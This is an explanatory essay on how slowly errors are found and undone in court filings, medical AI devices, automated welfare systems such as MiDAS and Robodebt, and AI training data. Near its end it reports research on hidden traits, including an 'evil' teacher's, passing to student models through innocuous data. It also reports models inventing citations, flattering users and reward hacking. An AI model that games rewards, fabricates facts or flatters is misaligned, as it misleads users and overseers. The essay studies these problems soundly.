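Lawyers cite earlier cases to persuade a judge, and language models invent those too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal tools that look up documents before they answer. Unlike readers of a research paper, the opposing lawyer has to answer the argument, usually by a deadline, and gains from showing that a case does not exist.

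Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on made-up material in three filings in an insurance dispute. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the clients in that case and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

AI errors in court filings can be detected quickly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem widely known, a passenger's lawyers filed a document citing invented cases on 1 March. Fourteen days later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the cases and explain themselves, then imposed a fine on 22 June. One famous case can't show how quickly such errors are typically detected, especially since a fake that nobody challenged would not have become famous.

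The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. His database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and does not consider invented citations a major problem.

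The decline may be smaller than it looks. Courts rule on a filing some time after they receive it, so the most recent fakes have had less time to enter the count. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of suspected and confirmed cases was still growing quickly. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 cases on 3 September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 by 28 October. Both trackers also depend on how hard their authors search.

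The database *AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by Charlotin, can't show what share of fakes opponents catch. It covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses any fake that neither the opponent nor the judge notices. People without lawyers are also poorly placed to check filings, so a professional's mistakes may go unchallenged when they are on the other side. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), most of the year's AI errors in British courts came from people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals, but the report also describes a senior prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court.

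Even so, an opponent in court could greatly shorten the time a recurring error goes unnoticed. If the same invented case appears in one filing after another and half of all opponents look it up, someone will expose it after two filings on average. In Topaz's audit, publishers had responded to 1.6% of the affected papers. If each paper had that chance of a response, an invented reference would appear in about 60 papers on average before a publisher responded to one.

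A court's finding can also warn other people, because judges normally give their reasons in public and Charlotin's database collects their decisions. The finding does not always change the result of the case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

An opposing lawyer is less likely to catch an error that both sides share. If a model misstates what a real judgment decided, and both lawyers rely on that model, neither has a reason to object. Suppose opponents who read the judgment themselves catch 90% of these errors. If half of all opponents ask the same model instead, and it repeats its mistake, the share caught falls to 45%. A judge who sees both lawyers agree on a point of law may also have no reason to look it up.

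## How soon are errors noticed in medicine and public administration, and what must then be undone?

Errors in medical and government software can last for years, and undoing the decisions based on them can take even longer. Sometimes people recognise the error early but can't get the responsible organisation to accept it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, government lawyers questioned the basic method before the first debt notice went out.

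### Why outcomes reveal so little

When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look it up. Hospitals and benefit offices rarely have an opponent with a reason to check their work, so an error may be noticed only through its consequences.

Suppose an AI program overlooks a small tumour on a scan and the patient returns with symptoms 18 months later. As the growth formula showed, a fast-spreading error can reach nearly everyone it ever will during an outcome delay that long. Even then, the doctor can't tell from one patient whether the program failed, because the tumour may have been too faint for anyone to see or may have appeared after the scan. A doctor in another city may have a similar patient, but neither doctor knows about the other's case.

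Treatment can also hide a mistake. If a program wrongly warns of an infection and the doctor prescribes antibiotics, the patient stays well and the warning seems to have been right.

People often know when a benefits agency has made a wrong decision about them. But they may blame a form they filled in badly years ago, and they can't see whether thousands of others received the same letter. The agency can compare the cases, but it has less reason to look for errors that bring in money.

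### Recalls of AI medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and records recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a faulty product. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation, with the middle half of recalls falling between 263 and 1,092 days.

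Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That figure is a share of recalls, not devices, and a fault that affected several devices was counted several times. Both studies used the FDA's list of AI devices, so they largely cover the same products and don't confirm each other independently.

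The median of 458 days leaves out recalls that had not yet happened, so it has the same bias as Qu's lifetimes for recent kernel bugs. The number of cleared devices rose from under 700 in 2023 to 1,247 by August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), so many have had little time to fail. Lee and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for this, which implies that manufacturers recall 3.4% of devices within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. About a fifth of the devices recalled within five years therefore have their first recall after the third year.

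Recalls cover only detected faults, so an AI program that misses a rare kind of fracture counts as a device without a recall if nobody notices. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so their data may omit quick repairs. Ren and colleagues also searched an FDA database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports of problems with the 43 recalled devices. They found none for 22 of the devices, so a hospital that watched those public sources might have had no warning.

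Authorisation does not mark the start of wide use either. If hospitals took six months to install a device, a recall on day 458 would come only about nine months after its first use. A fault introduced by a later software update would have been present for even less time. The 458 days also include the time the manufacturer took to investigate and decide on a recall, so they don't measure how long the fault took to detect.

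Many of the faults may have had little to do with AI. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware. The most common problem Ren and colleagues found, in 12 of the 43, concerned how people used the devices. In Lee and colleagues' data, manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from a sensor or a model.

Correction can continue for years after a recall begins. When Lee and colleagues collected their data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

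### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, so hospitals want to recognise it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, not a language model, but its weaknesses affected many hospitals at once.

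About three years passed before a large independent test appeared. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model missed 67% of these cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

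The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63.

Much of the difference came from how each side measured success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition had little clinical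 value.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 hospital patients. The model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, with only data from before doctors ordered a blood culture. A hospital that checked the model over whole stays could therefore have concluded that it worked well.

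Waiting for outcomes explains little of the three-year delay, because doctors can usually tell within days or weeks whether a patient had sepsis. The Michigan hospitals had about eight cases a day, so they had 100 within two weeks. With two thirds of cases missed, that would have been enough to reveal a serious problem. Most of the delay arose because nobody had done a suitable comparison of the scores with the outcomes and published the result.

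Epic objected that the study's researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had failed to acknowledge two other studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Local differences did matter, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A good result at one hospital was therefore poor evidence that the model worked elsewhere.

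The company began work on a replacement for the model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients' records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each trained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original model at every site. But false alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

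By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the new model came out. Some may have had good results with the original, and others may have lacked the staff to train and test a new model.

### The "basilar ganglia"

An error that any neurologist could recognise can stay in print for a long time. On 6 May 2024, Google published a paper introducing Med-Gemini, a group of AI models for medicine. In one example, the AI reported that a brain scan showed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an area of tissue that had died from lack of blood. No such part of the brain exists. The term combines the names of the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

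The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, reported the mistake to Google. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Google employees called it a typo, and the company changed the term in its blog post without saying so. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original output and explained in a caption that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data.

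Tangermann writes in *Doctors Horrified After Google’s Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part* that the error took over a year to be caught. The Verge's report came 15 months after the paper, but it says Moore looked at the paper "early on" and doesn't date the discovery, so the error may have been noticed in much less than a year. Correcting it took longer, since the paper still contained the error in August 2025.

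Google's explanation is plausible, because a misspelling that doctors often make would appear in the reports a model learns from. If it is right, other models trained on similar reports could repeat the mistake. But Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was more likely an invention by the model than a typo. A radiologist would probably understand the intended word, and no patient is known to have been harmed.

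A believable error in a medical record is more dangerous than an obvious one. Maulin Shah, an executive at the hospital group Providence, told The Verge about a note in which a person had recorded a positive cancer test as negative. An AI tool then read the note, repeated the false result and based further decisions on it. Undoing the error would then have meant correcting the repeated result and revisiting those decisions, as well as correcting the original note.

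### Michigan's fraud accusations

The longest records of what it takes to reverse automated decisions come from government systems that predate today's language models. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began deciding fraud cases with a computer system called MiDAS. The state wanted to cut costs and recover money after a recession left the agency deeply in debt. MiDAS also searched up to six years of earlier claims, so some accusations involved claims from as far back as 2007.

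The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency stopped their benefits, imposed large penalties, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. When they challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence. Public criticism grew, claimants sued in 2015, and the agency changed its automated system that year.

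The state's auditor examined MiDAS after the automatic accusations had ended. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in February 2016 the auditor found only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud accusation upheld. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this figure alone would not show how many of the other accusations were false. But the agency also did its own review, which finished in August 2017. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), it covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged an error rate of 93% in cases that no human had reviewed.

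The appeals could have exposed the problem much earlier. If the agency had normally won half its appeals, the theory of quickest change detection implies that even a monitor limited to one false alarm per million checks would have needed only about 33 appeal results to detect a fall to 8%. However, the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused. Many therefore could not appeal in time, which removed some of the evidence that the system was wrong.

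### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for a longer period, up to a year. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare department divided that total evenly across the fortnights and mistakenly treated the result as the person's actual income.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Robodebt would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and demand money back. The error most affected people with irregular earnings, which many people on benefits have.

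Robodebt pilots began in 2015, and the full online system started in September 2016. The department had previously investigated about 20,000 suspicious cases a year by hand. Robodebt's first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, more than 43 years of work at the old rate. It reached back to 2010, although the department's website told people they needed to keep payslips for only six months. If people didn't respond, or couldn't explain the difference, the system used the average.

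In late 2014, lawyers in a second department, which was responsible for social policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme gives this account in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

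The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The Federal Court found the practice unlawful soon afterwards.

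Estimates of the number of victims vary. The New Daily (2023) quotes a minister's figure of 433,000 victims and reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The higher figure may include people who received a demand but never paid.

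### When the institution already has the complaints

The two systems ran for different lengths of time, but in both the public criticism came before the institution gave way:

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2013 | Pilots in 2015, full launch in September 2016 |
| Early warnings | Claimants' challenges and public criticism by 2015 | Legal advice in late 2014, heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 |
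| Automatic decisions end | August 2015 | November 2019 |
| Official recognition | Auditor's findings in 2016, agency's review in 2017 | Government announcement and court ruling in late 2019 |
| People wrongly affected | About 40,000 | At least 433,000 |
| Money wrongly taken and repaid | US$20.8 million in refunds announced in 2017 | A$751 million, under a 2020 settlement |
| Latest compensation | US$20 million, approved in January 2024 | A$475 million, approved in June 2026 |

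For Robodebt, the detection latency was close to zero, because the lawyers had identified the flaw before it was in use. Nearly all of the delay was correction time. The people who knew about the flaw had no power to stop the scheme, and nobody with that power used it. Many more complaints would have made little difference, since the department already had plenty.

Complaints and appeals were also a poor way of exposing the error. The designers of Robodebt deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. Individuals could appeal to a tribunal, but a successful appeal corrected only that person's debt. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission recommended that officials identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions where people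 could find them. Without such steps, a department can keep using a method even after many people have separately won appeals against it.

Both governments had a financial reason to doubt the complaints. Robodebt was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that its budget package would save over five years. Officials who expected widespread overpayment could read a high number of debts as proof that the system worked, much as a company may read users' enthusiasm for a flattering chatbot as proof of a good update.

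### The cost of undoing decisions

Each system's errors took longer to clean up than the system had run. MiDAS issued automatic accusations for under two years, but compensation did not receive final approval until more than eight years after they ended. Robodebt lasted almost five years from its first pilots, and its clean-up will take at least eight and a half years. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments will not start until mid-2028.

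The refunds came much sooner than the compensation because they were simpler to calculate. Once it was settled that averaging alone could not justify a debt, the government could apply that conclusion to every debt of the same kind and work out the refunds from its own records. The consequences of a false debt, however, differed from person to person. Carr reports that people MiDAS had accused lost homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt and failed credit checks years later. Refunding the original sum doesn't make up for these losses, and nobody can calculate them from the agency's database.

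Compensation can also leave out some of the people affected. The US$20 million settlement in Michigan covered about 3,000 people, although the system had wrongly accused about 40,000. Eligibility depended partly on when the state had first taken someone's money (Michigan Public, 2022).

Robodebt's costs beyond the refunds are nearly as large as the refunds themselves. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* lists A$112 million in interest under the 2020 settlement. The new settlement adds A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. These total about A$660 million, or 88 cents for every dollar wrongly collected. The total excludes the cost of the staff who ran the scheme and of the Royal Commission, which had a budget of about A$30 million.

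A medical error can take more work to undo because there may be no rule that settles every case. Suppose an AI program has misread one kind of fracture and a hospital group must recheck 100,000 scans. At five minutes each, that is over 8,300 hours, or about four years for one full-time radiologist. A second AI model could recheck the scans faster, but it might make the same mistake.

### What carries over to AI models

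MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules rather than a model trained on vast amounts of text, but they show what can happen when one error enters many official decisions. Each person sees only their own case, and the only organisation able to compare cases has reasons not to. An AI model that screens benefit claims could put people in the same position. It could also damage past cases, as those systems did. Software can go through ten years of records in a few days, so an error can reach existing cases without waiting for new ones.

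Fixed rules are easier to investigate than language models. A lawyer could recognise the flaw in income averaging by reading a description of it, without waiting for outcomes, and the department could recalculate each debt exactly. Language models have no comparable rule to read, and their answers can change with the wording of a question. The Verge reports that Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, showed Google's MedGemma an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. The model identified the problem when the question included the patient's age and sex, but described the chest as normal when those details were left out. An investigator who repeats a past request with slightly different wording, or on a newer version of the model, may not see the error.

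Michigan and Australia also had lists of the people affected, with names, amounts and dates. A company whose chatbot has given wrong advice about benefits may have the conversations, but it doesn't know who acted on the advice. If a caseworker copied the advice into a decision, the official file may not show that an AI was involved. The clean-up would then start with a search for the affected cases, which neither government had to do on that scale.

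These two cases are probably worse than average. They are well documented because they became scandals, and an agency that quietly fixed a similar mistake within a month would have left little trace. The Royal Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal Robodebt's lack of a legal basis, so slow detection was not the only problem. An AI company can restore an older model within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That would stop new mistakes, but a benefits agency would still have to reopen each decision it had already made with the faulty version.

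## What happens when an error reaches training data before it is noticed?

An error in training data can outlast the model that made it, because later models may learn it too. In November 2025, OpenAI measured unusually frequent mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses, but it did not find the cause until about March 2026. By then it had already started training another model on examples that contained these mentions.

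### How an error passes from one model to the next

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and an error can enter at any of them. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of mostly web pages. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate a smaller set of example answers. They also reward it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

Errors spread slowly through web text, but one page can affect the models of every company that collects it. The fabricated citations now in journals can spread this way. Training data usually also contains correct text on the same subject, which can offset an error, unless the error concerns something obscure or invented, such as bixonimania. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that the AI-written text in a training set may come from several earlier generations of models.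 A mistake can therefore reappear in a later model even if the model before it did not make that mistake.

Errors reach training data more directly through fine-tuning examples, because developers often have an existing model write them. Reviewers may remove the answers they recognize as bad, but a silent error looks like a good answer and stays in.

Preference data record which of several answers a person or a grader judged better. If graders tend to favour answers that contain an error, training makes that error more common, even if it was rare at first. This happened when users' approval helped to make GPT-4o too flattering.

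An error can also spread through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually to get a smaller or cheaper model with similar abilities. The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes, and it may belong to a different company that never hears about the correction.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

The habit became noticeable with GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users complained in November 2025 that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

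OpenAI did not find these figures especially alarming. Mentioning goblins in metaphors was harmless, and no test score had dropped. But after the launch of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and a second analysis found that most of the goblin mentions came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

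The Nerdy instructions did not mention goblins. To find out where they came from, OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers the model gave to the same tasks during training, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, one of the reward signals, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

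A third of goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only the Nerdy answers earned the reward. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the rest of the model's behaviour.

Reusing the model's answers for training could then strengthen the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more such answers. When OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them, it became even more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

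OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. They added an instruction that suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention creatures.

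If the habit began with GPT-5.1, detection took a few weeks at most and diagnosis took about four months, but OpenAI says the habit may have begun earlier. The four months also overstate how long the analysis took, because they include a long period when nobody thought the matter urgent. A dangerous error would presumably have received more attention. But the goblin habit was unusually easy to investigate because anyone could count the mentions of goblins. Searching for one word would not reveal a model's tendency to understate a drug's risks, because the model could do so in thousands of ways.

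### How many models start training in the meantime

If a company starts training a new version every m days, and an error takes t days to detect and diagnose, about t/m versions start training before anyone knows what to remove. GPT-5.4 came out about four months after GPT-5.1, so if the version numbers reflect three successive releases, OpenAI released a new version about every 40 days.

At that pace, the Claude Code fault that Anthropic fixed after 15 days would usually have ended before the next version. An error that lasted 88 days, the median for the software defects that Patel and colleagues collected, could have entered two more versions. One that lasted three years, about as long as the Epic sepsis model went without a large independent test, could have entered 27 versions.

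These numbers are only a rough guide. Some new versions reuse most of an old model's training, and others may not use the affected data at all. But developers choose a model's training data before release, so a correction that arrives a week before launch is normally too late for that model's training, as the goblin correction was for GPT-5.5. Faster releases can therefore let an error into more models even if investigators work as quickly as before.

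### A nonsense phrase from scanned papers

Errors that enter through the web can last much longer. One example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which Snoswell and colleagues traced to digitization and translation errors. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so "scanning electron microscopy", a common laboratory technique, is easy to mistranslate.

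| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950s | A journal prints "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" in neighbouring columns |
| 2017 and 2019 | Two Iranian papers use the phrase in English |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, which reproduces the phrase |
| November 2022 | A chemist questions the phrase on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers |
| 2024 | A publisher retracts the paper that the chemist had questioned |
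| 2024 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 come out, and also reproduce the phrase |
| April 2025 | Snoswell and colleagues publish their tests of the models |

The chemist, a Russian who uses a pseudonym, told the software engineer Alexander Magazinov about the phrase. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Magazinov found it in several other papers. He guessed that it came from a badly scanned 1959 article, and that an AI model had then picked it up and put it into new text.

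Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in GPT-3 but not in the older GPT-2 or BERT. In one test of the later GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations of an old passage all contained the phrase. They could link it to Common Crawl partly because OpenAI had named that collection in its GPT-3 paper. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that companies are now often reluctant to describe their training data, for competitive reasons.

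About 29 months passed between the PubPeer comment and the published tests, and two major companies released models with the error in that time. The error remained on the web pages that developers collect even after it was publicly recognized. Publishers also disagreed about whether it was an error. Retraction Watch reports that Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a 2024 paper as a short way to say "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, which are not plants. Elsevier later issued a correction.

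The tests show that the models had learned the phrase, but not that models put it into the 22 papers that contained it by April 2025. The two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, so later authors could have copied the phrase or repeated the mistranslation. Retraction Watch reports that Nicholas Wise of the University of Cambridge, who investigates research fraud, matched the retracted paper to an advertisement for authorship, which suggests it came from a paper mill.

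Nobody appears to have published the same test on a 2026 model. Newer models may have learned from articles that explain the error. Such a model could correctly call the phrase nonsense when a user asks about it, yet still use it to complete the old passage. A good test would therefore include both direct questions and requests to write about laboratory methods.

### Model collapse and human-written text

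The phrase came from text that people wrote and machines misread. Researchers have studied a broader danger, model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, describes how rare events from the original data disappear and the models' behaviour narrows.

Chance explains part of this loss. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare side effect, and a new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if the previous model mentions the side effect at the correct rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 documents includes it. In that case, the new model never learns of it, and neither do any later models that learn only from its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other causes, imperfect training and limits on what a model can represent.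 It describes collapse as inevitable if developers train models only on model-written data.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which the original data follow a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution and each generation's output completely replaces the previous data. After T generations, the expected distance between the model's distribution and the original is at least

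1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn)),

where d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n is the smallest sample used. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If d is a tenth of n, it is at least 2.5% after 10 generations and 9.5% after 20. Doubling the number of generations therefore nearly quadruples this minimum while it is small, because each model starts from a distribution that is already wrong.

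Keeping human-written data largely prevents this kind of collapse. In the side-effect example, the original documents would return the missing fact to each new training set. *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that even 1% of real data changes the long-run behaviour. However, *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results measure different things, since a model can be stable and still learn less than it would have from the same amount of human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses that comparison with human text to define collapse.

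The protection depends on knowing which data are human-written. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the proposed remedies assume a developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels showing what is correct. Someone who collects web pages today may meet none of these conditions.

Model collapse alone doesn't favour false statements, because chance removes rare errors from training data as readily as rare facts. Collapse can still create shared errors if several models lose the same exception and give the usual advice to someone it doesn't suit. For one false statement to become steadily more common, something usually has to favour it, as the reward favoured goblins.

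A simple formula shows how selection and human text work against each other. Suppose that a share s of each training set comes from the previous model, which makes the error at a rate x, and that the rest comes from people, who make it at a rate h. If rewards or selection multiply the errors in the model-written part by a, the next training set contains the error at a rate of

s × a × x + (1 − s) × h.

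We also assume that each model makes the error as often as the error appears in its training set. With s = 1/2 and no selection (a = 1), any excess over the human rate halves with each generation. If selection makes the error 1.5 times as common (a = 1.5), its rate settles at twice the human rate. If selection doubles it (a = 2), the error keeps growing more common until it reaches its maximum rate.

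Removing the reward returns a to 1, but the existing excess fades gradually. If 90% of the training text came from the previous model, the excess would take 22 generations to fall to a tenth of its original size. Filtering can work faster because it removes examples directly. Human text would not eliminate "vegetative electron microscopy", because the human part of the collection also contains the error.

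### Traits that leave no visible trace

Filtering can remove an error from training data only if the examples contain some sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's data even when the data never mention the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After discarding anything except correctly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the lists and asked for its favourite animal. A control student learned from lists by a teacher without the preference.

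The students often adopted the teacher's preference, and the effect was larger for politicians than for animals. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher had been told to favour Trump named him in about 78%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the number lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from the control's. It scored an AUC of 0.53, barely above the 0.5 for guessing. A developer who inspected those lists would have had little chance of finding the preference.

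Some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. The effect was also generally weaker when the teachers continued chess openings instead of number lists.

The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time. In one test after training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

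More data can make a hidden trait easier to detect in the student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested 16 animal preferences. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal stood out from all the others in 2 cases. With 40,000, it did so in 14. They also trained students on unrelated material from a teacher with instructions to be evil, then counted unsafe answers to 300 questions:

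| Student's training data | Unsafe according to AI judges | Unsafe according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A company that tried out a small sample before using the full dataset could therefore miss most of the problem. But Dong and colleagues used LoRA, as did van der Weijden and colleagues, so their results don't contradict those of Nief and colleagues. It is still uncertain whether the effect matters when companies retrain whole models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's models, but they used a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

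Subliminal learning also seems less likely to carry an error between companies than within one. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer when teacher and student were different models. Dong and colleagues observed some transfer between model families, but the results were noisier. The experiments mostly tested preferences and general behaviour, so they give little evidence that a specific false fact, such as a wrong drug interval, would spread through unrelated text.

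### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training can also make later errors harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems. One common problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the task.

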